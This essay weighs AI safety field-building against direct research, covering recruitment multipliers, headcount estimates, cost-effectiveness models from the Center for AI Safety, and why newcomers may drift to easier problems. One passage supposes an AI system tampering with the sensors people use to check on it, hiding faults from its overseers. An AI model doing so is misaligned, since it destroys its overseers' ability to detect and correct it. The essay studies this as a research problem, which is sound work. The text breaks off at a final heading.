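# Multiplier effects in AI safety careers and field-building: when they are real and when they are overrated

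## The case for recruiting others, and the case against

AI safety is work on reducing the risk that advanced AI systems cause a catastrophe. Much of it is technical. Researchers test models for dangerous behaviour, study what happens inside them, or design ways to limit the damage that a misbehaving model could do. Most of the rest is policy work in governments, think tanks and advocacy groups. People in the field call all of this direct work. A capable person who wants to help could instead do field-building, which means bringing others into AI safety and making them better at it through courses, fellowships, events, career advice or writing. Some funders call this capacity-building. People who know the field well disagree about whether direct work or field-building does more good.

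In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (March 2026), Asya Bergal gives a simple version of the usual argument for field-building. Bergal makes field-building grants at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. She argues that someone who uses a little time to persuade an equally talented friend to do direct work for life, instead of spending that time on direct work, nearly doubles their own lifetime impact. For example, if a working life is forty years and the persuading takes three months, the two friends contribute seventy-nine and three-quarter years of direct work, compared with the forty that the first person would contribute alone.

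Bergal calls this the naive case and says it needs two premises. The first is about the value of the direct work the recruiter gives up, and the second is about how easily the recruiter can persuade people of similar ability. If only one friend in twenty changes career, or if the friends who do are much less able, the near-doubling disappears. Most of her evidence concerns the second premise and comes from Coefficient's surveys and individual career stories.

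The friend example also overstates the case for field-building as a career, because the recruiter loses only three months before returning to research. A full-time field-builder gives up direct work altogether, and so has to add more than one career as good as their own to come out ahead. The usual measure is the multiplier, which is the value of the direct work that field-building adds divided by the value of the direct work that its staff and mentors gave up. In the friend example it is forty years divided by three months, or 160, but for someone who spends a whole career recruiting and brings in one equally good researcher, it is one.

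Bergal nonetheless makes the stronger claim about whole careers. She thinks many of the people whom the larger safety organisations only just decide to hire could found a field-building organisation or join one early, and would do more good there. Her examples of these larger organisations include Apollo Research, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, which evaluate AI models; Redwood Research, which works on controlling untrusted models; the policy researchers at RAND and GovAI; Epoch, which tracks trends in AI; and the safety teams at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. She says she has no rigorous way to compare the two kinds of work and is giving her intuition.

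Bergal asked two people from Redwood for comment, and both partly agreed with her. Buck Shlegeris, its chief executive, said he did not know how many of those hires were able to found or steer such an organisation, but that any who were should strongly consider it. Ryan Greenblatt, its chief scientist, agreed that too few people do field-building, and added that researchers should give more of their own time to it because research and field-building help each other. If researchers who teach and mentor are good recruiters partly because they do research, Bergal's comparison could understate the loss from moving them out of research full time.

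The main objection to recruiting others is that newcomers may drift towards less important problems. They need results that a mentor or an employer can see, and some problems yield such results much sooner than others. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth compares the field to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. If the problems that yield quick results matter less, a field whose recruits favour them can double in size and gain little. *PSA*, a June 2026 post by two people who work in AI safety, says that very few people work directly on alignment for superintelligent AI, which means making systems far more capable than humans follow human instructions or values. They took no position on whether this was a mistake. One reply estimated that probably a few hundred people do direct alignment work, counting research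 on present-day models, and argued that such incremental work does help with later systems. The two sides disagree less about headcount than about which work will still be useful when AI is much stronger.

The case for recruiting also depends on how long recruits can contribute, since the friend in Bergal's example works on the problem "for the rest of their life". A commenter on her post guessed that perhaps half of the people who start in AI safety over the next year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability, and would therefore spend less on the early stages of recruitment. Replying to a similar worry, Bergal said that people, including some university students, often do useful work within a year of first getting involved, and that short timelines count mainly against programmes for high-school students. If recruits do become useful, recruiting can add working time even on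 a short timeline. Suppose both friends have only five working years, and the recruiter spends three months persuading the other, who then trains for a year. Together they still contribute eight and a half years, compared with five if the recruiter had worked alone. But the commenter's point is that many recruits may never become useful.

### The field and its programmes

The number of people working full time on reducing risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to more than a thousand by 2025, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026). This guide from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on how to do good with their careers, attributes some of the growth to public interest in AI and much of it to active recruitment.

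The later figure rests on Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). McAleese listed every organisation he could find and made what he calls an intuitive guess at each one's full-time staff, based on its team page, LinkedIn presence and output. He estimated about 600 people in technical work and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in his 2022 count. The total grew by about 40 per cent a year. The curves he fitted to the whole period since 2010 show slower growth, at 21 per cent a year for technical staff and roughly 30 per cent for the others.

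Part of the jump since 2022 may be better counting. One commenter noticed that McAleese's new estimates for past years were consistently higher than his old ones, and suggested that the 2025 total might also be too low by half or more. McAleese gave another reason for the higher past figures: his new model assigns each organisation its present staff for every year since its founding. He also leaves out people who work on safety only part-time, but includes some organisations, such as MATS, that mainly do field-building. "Over a thousand" is therefore reliable only as an order of magnitude. Newer figures cover only part of the field. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a Bloomberg column from March, roughly estimated that the people working on safety at the AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight.

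People reach these jobs through several kinds of programme. University groups are student societies that read and argue about AI risk, and they often steer their keener members towards something more demanding. Courses teach a set curriculum, usually online and in weekly discussions with a facilitator, while people keep their job or degree. Bootcamps are short and full-time, and teach practical skills, mostly in machine learning. Fellows spend some months doing research or policy work under a mentor. Many people go through more than one of these programmes, which makes it hard to tell which one led them to the job.

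Four organisations come up again and again:

- BlueDot Impact runs online courses on AI safety and helps its students find work in the field.
- ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a bootcamp of a few weeks that teaches machine-learning engineering to people who want to do safety research.
- MATS is a research fellowship that full-time Stanford students started on the side; The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview with its co-executive director, introduces it as the largest pipeline of AI safety researchers in the world.
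- Kairos supports university groups with money and advice, trains their organisers through its Pathfinder Fellowship, and runs SPAR, which pairs trainees with research mentors remotely.

Most of the training is for researchers. Kairos and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley that also runs fellowships, estimate that about 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026, and only about 300 as fellows of any other kind. Even if some people attend two programmes, there will be around three times as many research fellows as the number of people McAleese found in all technical safety work in 2025. Unless the field is about to grow very fast, a large share of these fellows will not find a research post in it.

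Coefficient pays for much of this. Bergal's team gave away over $150 million in 2025, mostly but not only for work related to AI, and its eleven staff make up a third of Coefficient's capacity for AI grants. She lists MATS, BlueDot, Constellation, 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism among its biggest grantees. Many of the field's earlier recruits came from the movement the Centre supports, which is devoted to doing the most good with limited resources. The two fullest statements of the case for field-building, from Bergal and 80,000 Hours, are not independent. 80,000 Hours receives money from Bergal's team, cites her claim about marginal hires with approval, and thanks her for comments on a draft. Their agreement should therefore count for less than agreement between unconnected sources, though these ties don't make the argument wrong.

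### From one programme to five questions

80,000 Hours adds a worked example to Bergal's argument. BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, and nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time jobs in AI safety. If the courses made each of those thousand only 10 per cent more likely to join the field, BlueDot's team of seven would be responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. Each team member would then probably have done more for AI safety than they would have in an ordinary direct role.

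The 10 per cent is an illustration that nobody has measured. At 1 per cent, the same sum gives ten careers, which is still more than seven, but the margin is small enough for factors left out of the calculation to matter. 80,000 Hours notes that facilitators who are not on the staff did part of the work and that some alumni will leave the field, though others have yet to take their first job in it. The thousand is also hard to reconcile with McAleese's count. If the whole field had about 1,100 people in 2025, BlueDot's former students would make up nearly all of it. More likely, the field has grown since then and the two counts use different definitions of an AI safety job, so some of the thousand may hold jobs that McAleese would have left out.

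The guide's other main argument is that too few people do this work. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy received thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship, but heard from only a few qualified people when it advertised for someone to help run the fellowship. Similarly, most participants in Kairos's programme for group organisers have so far gone on to research, although their experience suits them to field-building. These are good reasons to think that an extra field-builder is hard to replace, but weaker evidence that field-building is the better use of a talented person. 80,000 Hours also lists ordinary reasons to avoid it: median pay is lower than in technical roles, the path in is unclear, and the experience counts for less outside AI safety. People may be turning these jobs down for these reasons, not because they have misjudged how much good the jobs do.

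The thousands of applicants are also an argument against recruiting more people, because one more recruit may take a programme place that somebody else would have used just as well. But according to the guide, talent is so uneven that the best candidate for a job is often much better than the next, and some jobs stay empty despite hundreds of applications. Whether this is true of typical recruits as well as exceptional ones is an empirical question, as are most of the points on which the two sides disagree. These points come down to five questions.

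1. Would the person have come anyway? BlueDot's hundred careers depend almost entirely on the answer. A programme may also bring someone in a year or two early, which is worth something, but far less than a career.
2. Would someone else have filled the post? If a person about as good was next in line, the field has gained little from the recruit, however grateful the recruit may be.
3. How good is the recruit's work? Bergal's friend is as talented as the person who recruits them. Real recruits vary enormously, and a few of them may account for most of a programme's value.
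4. What do recruits work on? Even an excellent researcher adds little by spending a career on a problem that does not matter, and could do harm by making AI systems more powerful without making them safer.
5. What did recruiting them cost? Besides the money, there is the direct work that staff and mentors gave up, and whatever the recruit was doing before. One commenter asked Bergal why a person with ten years' experience of feeding the homeless should move to AI safety at all.

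## How a multiplier is calculated

The answers to the five questions fit into one formula:

multiplier = (people added × years each works + people accelerated × years each gains) × share not displaced × relative quality ÷ staff and mentor years

The terms mean the following.

- People added are those who entered the field and would not have come without the programme.
- The years each works run from the start of a recruit's useful work until the recruit leaves, or until AI makes the work pointless.
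- People accelerated would have come anyway, but later. They count only for the time they gain.
- The share not displaced is the share of recruits' posts that nobody about as good would otherwise have filled. It depends on whether employers are short of good applicants.
- Relative quality compares a year of a recruit's work with a year of the direct work that the staff and mentors would have done. A recruit who is equally productive scores one.
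- Staff and mentor years are the person-years of direct work that those people gave up.

A hypothetical fellowship has 30 trainees, 24 of whom enter the field. Six of them would not have entered otherwise, and each works in it for four years. The other 18 enter half a year sooner than they would have. Half of the 24 posts would otherwise have gone to someone about as good. A year of a recruit's work is worth half a year of a staff member's, and running the fellowship takes 8 person-years of staff and mentor time.

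The six people contribute 24 years and the eighteen gain 9. Displacement halves these figures to 12 and 4.5, and relative quality halves them again to 6 and 2.25. The multiplier is (6 + 2.25) / 8, or about 1.0, so the staff and mentors would have done about as much good by staying in research.

Now suppose that 12 of the 24 would not have come otherwise. The same steps give (12 + 1.5) / 8, or about 1.7, which makes the fellowship clearly better than direct work. The two versions have the same number of alumni in the same jobs and differ only in what six people would have done without the fellowship, which nobody can observe. Each trainee who moves from "would have come later" to "would not have come" adds about 0.11 to the multiplier.

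The other terms are just as hard to measure, and multiplying them compounds the errors. If the share not displaced could be anywhere from a quarter to three quarters, and relative quality anywhere from a quarter to one, the multiplier for the first version of the fellowship could be anywhere from 0.26 to 3.1. The 80,000 Hours calculation for BlueDot leaves both terms out, which amounts to setting them at one. Setting each at a half reduces BlueDot's hundred careers to twenty-five, still well above its staff of seven. But if the courses made people only 1 per cent more likely to join the field, the ten careers become two and a half, which is fewer than the staff.

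Multiplying average quality by the number of people added works only if those people are about as good as the other recruits. The most able trainees may be the most likely to have entered the field anyway. If the six people the fellowship added were worth a tenth of a staff member each, and the eighteen it accelerated were still worth half a staff member each, the multiplier would fall from 1.0 to 0.4. The opposite is also possible, since outstanding recruits are the hardest to replace.

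The formula leaves out the good that recruits were doing before, which matters if the fellowship draws people from other useful work. It also counts all mentoring time as lost research time, although a good trainee may finish a project that the mentor wanted done. A careful estimate would subtract the value of the recruits' previous work and count only the mentors' net loss.

### Drift, and when it cancels

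The calculation so far counts a recruit's year the same whatever the recruit works on. Suppose instead that recruits drift to less important problems, so that four fifths of their work is worth a tenth as much as the rest. An average year is then worth 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28 of a year on the important problems, and the fellowship's multiplier falls from 1.7 to about 0.5.

That calculation assumes that the staff and mentors would have spent all their own time on the important problems. If their work would have had the same mix as the recruits', the 8 years they gave up were also worth only 0.28 each. The 0.28 then applies to both the years gained and the years given up, so it cancels and the multiplier returns to 1.7. If half of the staff's work would have gone to the important problems, their average year is worth 0.55 and the multiplier is about 0.9. For a person choosing between research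 and field-building, drift therefore lowers the multiplier only if recruits would drift further from the important problems than that person would.

One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* thinks most current alignment work is useless, and considers this normal because "most work in any field is useless". Someone who believes this has no particular reason to prefer direct work to recruiting, unless they think their own research is an exception. Some experienced researchers, particularly mentors, have grounds to think so. People usually want to learn from a mentor's judgement about problems, and a year of a mentor's time may be worth far more than a year of typical work in the field.

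Even when drift cancels out of the multiplier, both the work gained and the work lost shrink to about a quarter of their former value, so a funder who could spend the money on another cause should still care about drift. The cancelling fails if some of the work does harm, for example by making AI systems more powerful. If the recruits' work and the staff's were both harmful on balance, dividing one negative number by the other would still give a positive multiplier.

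### Recruits who recruit, short timelines and a growing field

Some recruits go on to recruit others, and crediting the first programme with all of them can produce implausibly large multipliers. If each recruit brings in 0.2 further people who would not have come otherwise, and each of those does the same, the total is 1.25 people for every original recruit, including that recruit. At 0.5, the total is two. At one or more, the total grows without limit in theory. For example, if six people each bring in two others, and every new generation does the same two years later, the generation recruited after sixteen years has more than 1,500 people, which is more than the whole field had in 2025.

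Several things stop this. Recruiting takes time from direct work, and if everyone in the chain only recruits, it produces no safety research. The number of people with the right skills and interest is finite, so as more recruiters look for them, more of the people they find would have heard about AI safety from someone else anyway. New recruits also need supervisors. Ryan Kidd of MATS, commenting on a post by Holton about training programmes, argued that the number of good research leads is the main limit on the field's "carrying capacity". On that view, training someone who can lead research allows the field to take on more people, while training another junior researcher uses up some of its capacity.

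Chains can also lead to double counting. Holton points out that many people go to MATS after AI Safety Camp, another research training programme, so comparing the two on cost per researcher produced makes little sense. If both programmes take full credit for the same researcher, their totals add up to more researchers than exist. Giving the first programme full credit for everyone its recruits later recruit has the same effect.

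If advanced AI arrives soon, the years term shrinks. Suppose AI systems take over the research eighteen months after the invented fellows start work. The six people the fellowship added would then contribute 9 years instead of 24, and the multiplier in the first version would fall from 1.0 to about 0.6. The staff and mentors would still spend 8 years, because their work comes at the start.

The eighteen people who started half a year sooner still gain 9 years between them, so acceleration now accounts for half of the benefit. This gain may even be easier to defend when time is short. If someone would have worked in the field for four years whenever they started, starting sooner moves those years without adding any. But if AI ends everyone's useful work on the same date, starting half a year sooner adds half a year of work. Short timelines therefore favour programmes for people who are nearly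 ready to contribute.

Each added researcher may also be worth less than the last, because the first few people take the most promising problems. A simple assumption is that every doubling of the field is worth the same amount, so an extra person in a field of 1,000 adds about half as much as one in a field of 500. The staff member who returned to research would also be one more researcher in the same field, so this alone doesn't count against recruiting. But recruits do their work later, when the field may be larger. On McAleese's count, the field has been growing by about 40 per cent a year. If that continued, a recruit's second year would be worth 0.71 of a year's work today, the third 0.51 and the fourth 0.36. The four years together would be worth 2.6 years of work today, and the fellowship's 1.0 would fall to about 0.8.

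Returns need not diminish so smoothly. Some projects need a team, and a fifth member may let the team finish a project that four people could not. Nobody has measured how returns change as more people join AI safety.

### The Center for AI Safety's models

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit that does both research and field-building, had models of this kind built for its own programmes and a few others. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* covers a prize, a social and a workshop at machine-learning conferences. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* covers courses, student groups and stipends. Both papers consider only technical research, so a recruit who goes into policy adds nothing to the estimated benefit. Some of the programmes had already changed or closed by then, and the figures show how CAIS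 reasoned at the time but are of little use as a guide to present costs.

The unit is the quality-adjusted research year. It equals 2,000 hours of work done now by a research scientist who has average ability for the machine-learning community, is at peak productivity, and stays in AI. The topic must be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to keep models reliable when someone deliberately feeds them misleading inputs. The modellers scale other work up or down from there, counting a professor as ten scientists and an engineer or a PhD student as a tenth of one.

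For each participant they multiply these weights together and add up the result over sixty years:

research years = job weight × ability × sum over the career of (hours worked × relevance of topic × productivity × time discount × chance of still being in AI)

A programme's benefit is the difference between the research years expected with it and without it. Its cost-effectiveness is that benefit divided by its cost in millions of dollars. In a simple example, a $100,000 programme gives each of 100 scientists a 1 per cent chance of switching from an irrelevant topic to adversarial robustness for the next sixty years. Each scientist contributes 0.6 of a research year on average, so the programme yields 60 research years, or 600 per $1 million.

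The calculation for the social at the NeurIPS conference shows how much each later step changes the answer. With the simplest assumptions about participants, it yields 180 research years. Weighting people by their jobs raises this to 400, because many professors came. The modellers' estimates of topic relevance then raise it to 2,100. Finally, it falls to 150 after allowing for productivity over a career, people leaving AI and a discount of 20 per cent a year on later research.

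The table below adds a column, found in neither report, that divides each result by the result for paying a talented research scientist for one year. This ratio is the closest thing to a multiplier in these models.

| Programme | Cost | Research years | Per $1 million | Relative to paying a scientist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 | 170 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 | 19 |
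| Trojan Detection Challenge (prize) | $65,000 | 26 | 390 | 2.3 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 | 2.0 |
| One scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 | 1 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 | 0.8 |
| One PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 | 0.2 |
| MLSS, a summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 | 0.1 |
| Atlas Fellowship for high-school students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 | 0.03 |

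These ratios compare amounts of money, whereas the multiplier compares amounts of working time. If money is scarce, spending can be converted into working time and included in the multiplier. Suppose the invented fellowship also spent $1 million that would otherwise have paid two scientists as good as its staff for a year, at the $500,000 each that CAIS assumed. This would raise the fellowship's total input from 8 person-years to 10 and lower its multiplier from 1.0 to 0.8.

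The formula also leaves out displacement, because it counts only what the participants themselves do, with and without the programme. This hardly matters for a professor who already has a post and changes topic, but it may matter a good deal for an undergraduate competing for a PhD place, since another student would probably have taken the place.

### Which assumptions drive the results

The social comes out 74 times as cost-effective as the Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest to find hidden triggers planted in a model. Most of the gap comes from cost. Each participant cost about $15 at the social and about $300 in the contest. Together with the numbers of people involved, this accounts for a factor of about 19. The mix of jobs adds a factor of about 6, because the social drew professors and the contest drew many engineers. Differences in relevance reduce the gap by about a third. The final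 step, which discounts later research, barely changes it.

The social's cost, about $15 per attendee, is at least roughly known, but its effect is much less certain. The modellers counted about 350 attendees, including anyone who stayed for more than five minutes, and estimated that each produced an average of over 0.4 extra research years. To reach this figure, they assumed that the social made attendees' research very slightly more relevant for the rest of their careers, by about a twentieth to a tenth of the relevance of adversarial robustness, and they counted each professor ten times. The most impressive figure in the table therefore depends on a guess about a small effect on everyone who came, with no record of what any of them did afterwards.

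A conference has only so many people to invite, so spending $1 million on socials would not yield 29,000 research years. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* finds that the social scales less well than the workshop. The modellers did not conclude from the gap in cost-effectiveness that CAIS should stop running workshops or prizes.

Relevance affects the results most. The modellers assume that before the prize, entrants spent half their research on topics such as finding hidden triggers, rated ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, and half on topics rated a tenth as relevant. That gives an average of 5.05. They assume that after the prize, 2 per cent of the research of scientists, professors and PhD students shifts to the better topic, which raises the average to 5.15. Most of the prize's long-term benefit comes from that increase of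 0.1. A hypothetical prize for work on stopping AI systems from seeking power, which they rate a hundred times as relevant as adversarial robustness, yields 490 research years instead of 26, with a smaller budget and the same 2 per cent shift.

The modellers accept that two plausible views about which topics matter could change a programme's result more than a thousandfold. The model uses CAIS's opinion of each topic, so the dispute over drift applies here too. The modellers estimated how participants' research topics shifted by asking practitioners what participants had worked on before and after the programme, and called this "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter". They recommended comparing participants' research records with those of a control group. They describe most of their inputs as first-pass guesses, adjusted until consistent with one another. One reader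 of *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* asked which inputs came from CAIS's own views and which from evidence such as feedback surveys, since the report does not separate them.

The 20 per cent discount most affects programmes for young people. At that rate, an endless career starting today is worth only five years of research done now, and one starting in eight years is worth less than a year. Together with the allowances for productivity and for people leaving AI, the discount cuts the Atlas Fellowship's result about seventyfold, compared with about twentyfold for the student group, which includes PhD students. The modellers justify the rate by the field's growth, since one more person matters more among three researchers than among three hundred. They also mention the opposite view, that the best safety work needs more advanced models and so can only happen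 later. The student group ranks first among the student programmes if the discount is very high, and joint last if it is very low.

Ability doesn't affect the gap between the social and the prize, because the modellers gave everyone at the professional events an ability of one, the average for machine-learning researchers. But it greatly affects the comparison with direct work. Readers of the student report asked how paying one scientist for one year could yield 84 years of research. A reply from the modelling side confirmed that the scientist is assumed to be ten times as able as the average researcher and to work on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Multiplying the two gives 100, which discounting and productivity reduce to 84.

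Another reader found that the published code set every ability parameter to one, and asked where the factor of ten came from. Average ability also came out as one in every model, although the report gives averages between 0.9 and 1.5 for the student programmes. The factor of ten must enter the baseline somewhere, because a year at ability one and relevance ten could not be worth more than ten research years. But neither report shows that a funder could reliably find a scientist ten times as able as the average. Paying a scientist of average ability would yield about 17 research years per $1 million, and even the summer course, at 19, would do slightly better.

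## Why new researchers might choose easier problems

Recruiting is less valuable when newcomers drift further from the important problems than the people who train them would. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), John Wentworth tried to explain why newcomers might do so. He had largely given up hope that alignment researchers would settle on shared methods and then make much faster progress, because most of the field seemed to him to be working on whatever was easy. Few people seemed to be working on the problems that could decide whether humanity survives.

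Wentworth takes that judgement as given in the post. He links to older writing that criticises particular research plans, and says that answering every researcher's defence of their own work would take hundreds of pages. He tries instead to explain how a field could get into this state. A reader can therefore accept his account of why people gather on easy problems and still think that those problems are the right ones to solve, as he acknowledges.

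### How people end up on easy problems

His explanation is mostly about who stays in the field. He imagines two computer science graduates from a middling university, Alice and Bob, who each join a programme such as MATS or AI Safety Camp, or get a small grant. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. Bob spends the same time on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a human judge can spot mistakes. Alice learns why her problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance, the technical side of regulating AI. Bob has small but visible results and feels he is making progress, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him.

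Nobody in this story behaves badly. Alice is right that she has made no progress, and a funder who stops paying people without results is being careful with money. But funders can easily see whether Bob has results, and can hardly tell whether those results make anyone safer. If only people with visible results stay, most of the field will end up working on problems that yield results quickly, regardless of how important those problems are.

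Wentworth thinks that many newcomers turn away from the hard problem before anyone judges their results. Carol, like Alice, starts by working on eliciting latent knowledge. She notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. In extreme cases, nobody could then see that anything was wrong, so researchers could not find a fault, fix it and test again. She briefly wonders whether there is a way to solve the problem without relying on accurate sensors. Wentworth considers this the first moment she thinks about the real problem. She sees nowhere to begin and within seconds goes back to something easier, which he calls flinching.

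Carol justifies working on the easier problem after she has chosen it. She may add a simplifying assumption and claim that the problem is impossible without it. She may say that solving an easier version would still be useful progress, or that her work is meant for near-term AI systems, which can then help with the rest. Wentworth thinks that most often she never considers whether the easier problem helps with superintelligence, because the people around her treat her work as useful. He expects that if someone argues her out of one reason, she will soon give another.

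This part of the argument is hard to test, because simplifying a problem is also a common and often successful way to start on it. A researcher who simplifies for good reasons would describe it in much the same words as Carol. Wentworth apologises for speculating about what other people are thinking. His one piece of outside evidence is a workshop in which people tried to solve levels of a puzzle game at the first attempt and apparently kept adding assumptions of this kind. The organiser could tell that those assumptions were wrong because every level has a solution, but nobody can yet check Carol's assumptions that way.

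AI companies also choose among views of safety, and Wentworth thinks they favour the convenient ones. He imagines a chief executive called Sam, who wants to win the race to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Sam also needs a safety strategy, perhaps as political cover and perhaps because he is sincerely worried but prone to rationalise. He consults two respected thinkers, Eliezer and Paul. Eliezer believes that alignment is very difficult and that racing is incompatible with it. Paul's view, read loosely, sometimes allows racing. Sam adopts Paul's view as company policy, and the version that spreads among his staff is more favourable to racing than Paul's own view.

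The first names match those of OpenAI's chief executive and two well-known safety researchers, but Wentworth presents the story as hypothetical and gives no evidence that it happened. It is still plausible, because a company that agreed with Eliezer would have to stop building its main product. One reviewer rejected most of *The Field of AI Alignment* but agreed that people at AI companies have real incentives to think alignment is easy. These incentives could also influence recruits who never work at such a company, because anyone who hopes to join its safety team has a reason to learn the kind of research it approves of.

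### What selection does to a hundred recruits

A hypothetical example shows how strong the selection could be. Suppose 100 recruits start research, 20 on a hard problem and 80 on easy ones. After six months, 10 per cent of those on the hard problem and 70 per cent of the others have results. People with results stay and the rest leave. That keeps two people on the hard problem and 56 on the easy ones, so the hard problem's share has fallen from 20 per cent to about 3 per cent, though it still has two more researchers than before the recruits started.

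What happens in the next six months depends on why those two succeeded. If they were lucky and face the same odds again, the chance that either of them gets another result is only one in five, and both will probably leave the hard problem. If they are unusually able, they may keep getting results while another 30 per cent of the people on the easy problems leave. The hard problem's share would then rise to about 5 per cent.

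Luck and ability also call for different remedies. If every researcher on the hard problem has a 10 per cent chance of a result in any half-year, a funder could wait, and after two years about seven of the original 20 would have one. But if only two of the 20 could ever make progress, paying the other 18 for longer would achieve nothing. Waiting wouldn't prevent flinching either, because Carol changes problem before any funder looks at her results. If 40 researchers had meant to work on the hard problem and only 20 started, preventing the flinch might have kept four people instead of two.

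Recruits who leave the hard problem may still contribute to the field. Alice may do excellent work in technical governance. She counts as a loss in the example only because it is about a single problem.

### Dilution and crowding out

Suppose the field had 50 people before the recruits arrived, ten of them working on the hard problem. With the 58 recruits who stay, it has 108, of whom 12 work on the hard problem. The hard problem's share has fallen from 20 per cent to 11 per cent, although the number of people working on it has risen by a fifth. Someone who goes to the field's conferences every year and finds more and more of the work pointless may be seeing only this dilution.

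Crowding out is different because newcomers reduce the useful work that other people do. Suppose there is money for only 50 posts, and funders prefer people who have had a result in the past half-year. The ten people who were already on the hard problem face the same odds as the recruits, so in a typical half-year only one of them has a result, compared with 28 of the other 40. This did not matter before the recruits came, because there were 50 posts for 50 people. Now 87 people with recent results compete for those posts, and only three of these people work on the hard problem. If the funders choose among the 87 at random, about two people will end up working on the hard problem, down from ten.

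With money for 108 posts, the same recruits and the same preference for visible results would do no such harm. All 87 people with results would have a post, and the 21 established researchers without results could keep theirs. Whether newcomers dilute the field or crowd others out therefore depends partly on how fast its funding grows. One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* expects much more money soon, from donors who work at Anthropic and from wider public alarm about AI, and thinks good people and projects will then be scarcer than funds. If so, a recruit is less likely to take a salary that someone else would have received. Recruits would still compete for experienced mentors, whose number cannot grow as quickly as a budget.

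In this example, very little crowding out would cancel the gain. Recruitment added two people to the hard problem and 56 to the easy ones. If those 56 drive away two of the ten people already working on the hard problem, or one for every 28 newcomers, the hard problem has gained no one. If they drive away three, fewer people work on it than before the recruitment.

Wentworth worries mostly about attention. He thinks easy work succeeds because it spreads, as newcomers see what their peers praise and do more of it. People working on the hard problems are then surrounded by colleagues who reward something else. One reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* objected that the field has grown every year, including in many approaches to agent foundations, the mathematical study of what beliefs, goals and decisions are in any reasoning system. Wentworth tends to favour this kind of theoretical work.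 If it has been growing, dilution fits the record better than crowding out, although it might have grown faster without the competition.

A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* thinks crowding out is happening. In the commenter's view, much field-building undermines what other field-building has achieved, so some programmes are predictably very good for the world and others very bad. The commenter's rough test is whether a programme's recruits end up in places that reward them for building more powerful AI or becoming more powerful themselves, or in places that reward them for helping people understand the situation accurately. The commenter also complains that when someone points out a promising line of research, others borrow its name for something else to attract staff, investment or political cover. This kind of crowding out would be especially hard to detect,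 because the approach would appear to be thriving if one counted the people working under its name. The commenter gave no examples, so it is hard to judge how common this is.

Drift can also do harm if the easier work makes AI more dangerous. A large group of recruits could then undo what a few others achieve. In the example, the 56 would cancel the benefit of the two if each did a twenty-eighth as much harm as one researcher on the hard problem does good. If the easier work is useless but harmless, and doesn't crowd out work on the hard problem, drift can make recruiting a poor use of money and time, but it can't reduce the field's useful work.

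Work other than research can also do damage. Bergal writes that field-building might misrepresent important ideas to large audiences, put off people who would have been sympathetic, or give influence to people who make the field worse. She thinks these effects are real, but that the benefits have probably been much larger.

The discussion of *What just happened*, Richard Ngo's retrospective on AI alignment, includes the harsher charge that the alignment community set out to advance alignment faster than capabilities and mostly did the reverse. One participant offered an explanation close to Wentworth's, that capabilities were much easier to advance. Another asked what the balance between the two would have been if nobody had publicly attempted alignment research. Ngo also faced the objection that deep new concepts about intelligence would presumably help people build more powerful AI too.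 He replied that he thinks such work favours alignment, but that he still has to explain why. Unless he can, researchers can't assume that working on harder problems will keep them from doing damage.

### Whether the easier problems matter less

The best answer to Wentworth is that people should consider their chances of success. A reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* argued that much of what he criticises is researchers correctly choosing tractable problems, but agreed that they sometimes choose a problem only because it is easy. Suppose a recruit has a 10 per cent chance of a result on a hard problem and a 70 per cent chance on an easy one. The hard problem is the better choice only if a result on it is worth more than seven times as much.

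Wentworth would put the value of most easy results close to zero, so no difference in the odds of success could justify working on them. He and the reviewer could therefore agree about who stays in the field and why, but still disagree about whether it matters.

*How hard a problem is alignment* takes a far more hopeful view of the work so far. It roughly estimates that alignment is 10 to 20 per cent done, partly because of progress in aligning language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. It also concludes that the work is not on track to finish in time, and proposes more than doubling the field's growth rate. That proposal makes sense if the remaining work resembles what researchers have already done, but if most of it is what Wentworth regards as the core problem, more recruits of the same kind might not bring the field much closer to finishing.

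Another reply is that he expects too much of a young field. The researcher Leo Gao commented that in many fields most work is bad, often predictably and partly because of poor incentives, but a few people do good work anyway. This is a good answer to the complaint about dilution, because a funder who expects one useful researcher in 20 can be content to pay for all 20. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that the other 19 crowd out the useful one by making it harder to find money, colleagues or an audience.

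A more sympathetic reviewer found the idea of flinching insightful but questioned the assumption that good researchers must work directly on the central problem. This reviewer argued that people with well-developed curiosity and research taste can do great alignment work without trying to solve the whole problem, and that the field might do better to aim at deep scientific understanding. If so, Carol may be right to turn to something else that puzzles her. But the argument depends on her having good taste, which most newcomers have had little time to develop, so it applies better to an experienced researcher who follows a hunch than to a recruit who copies whatever the last group of trainees did.

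### Whether to recruit different people

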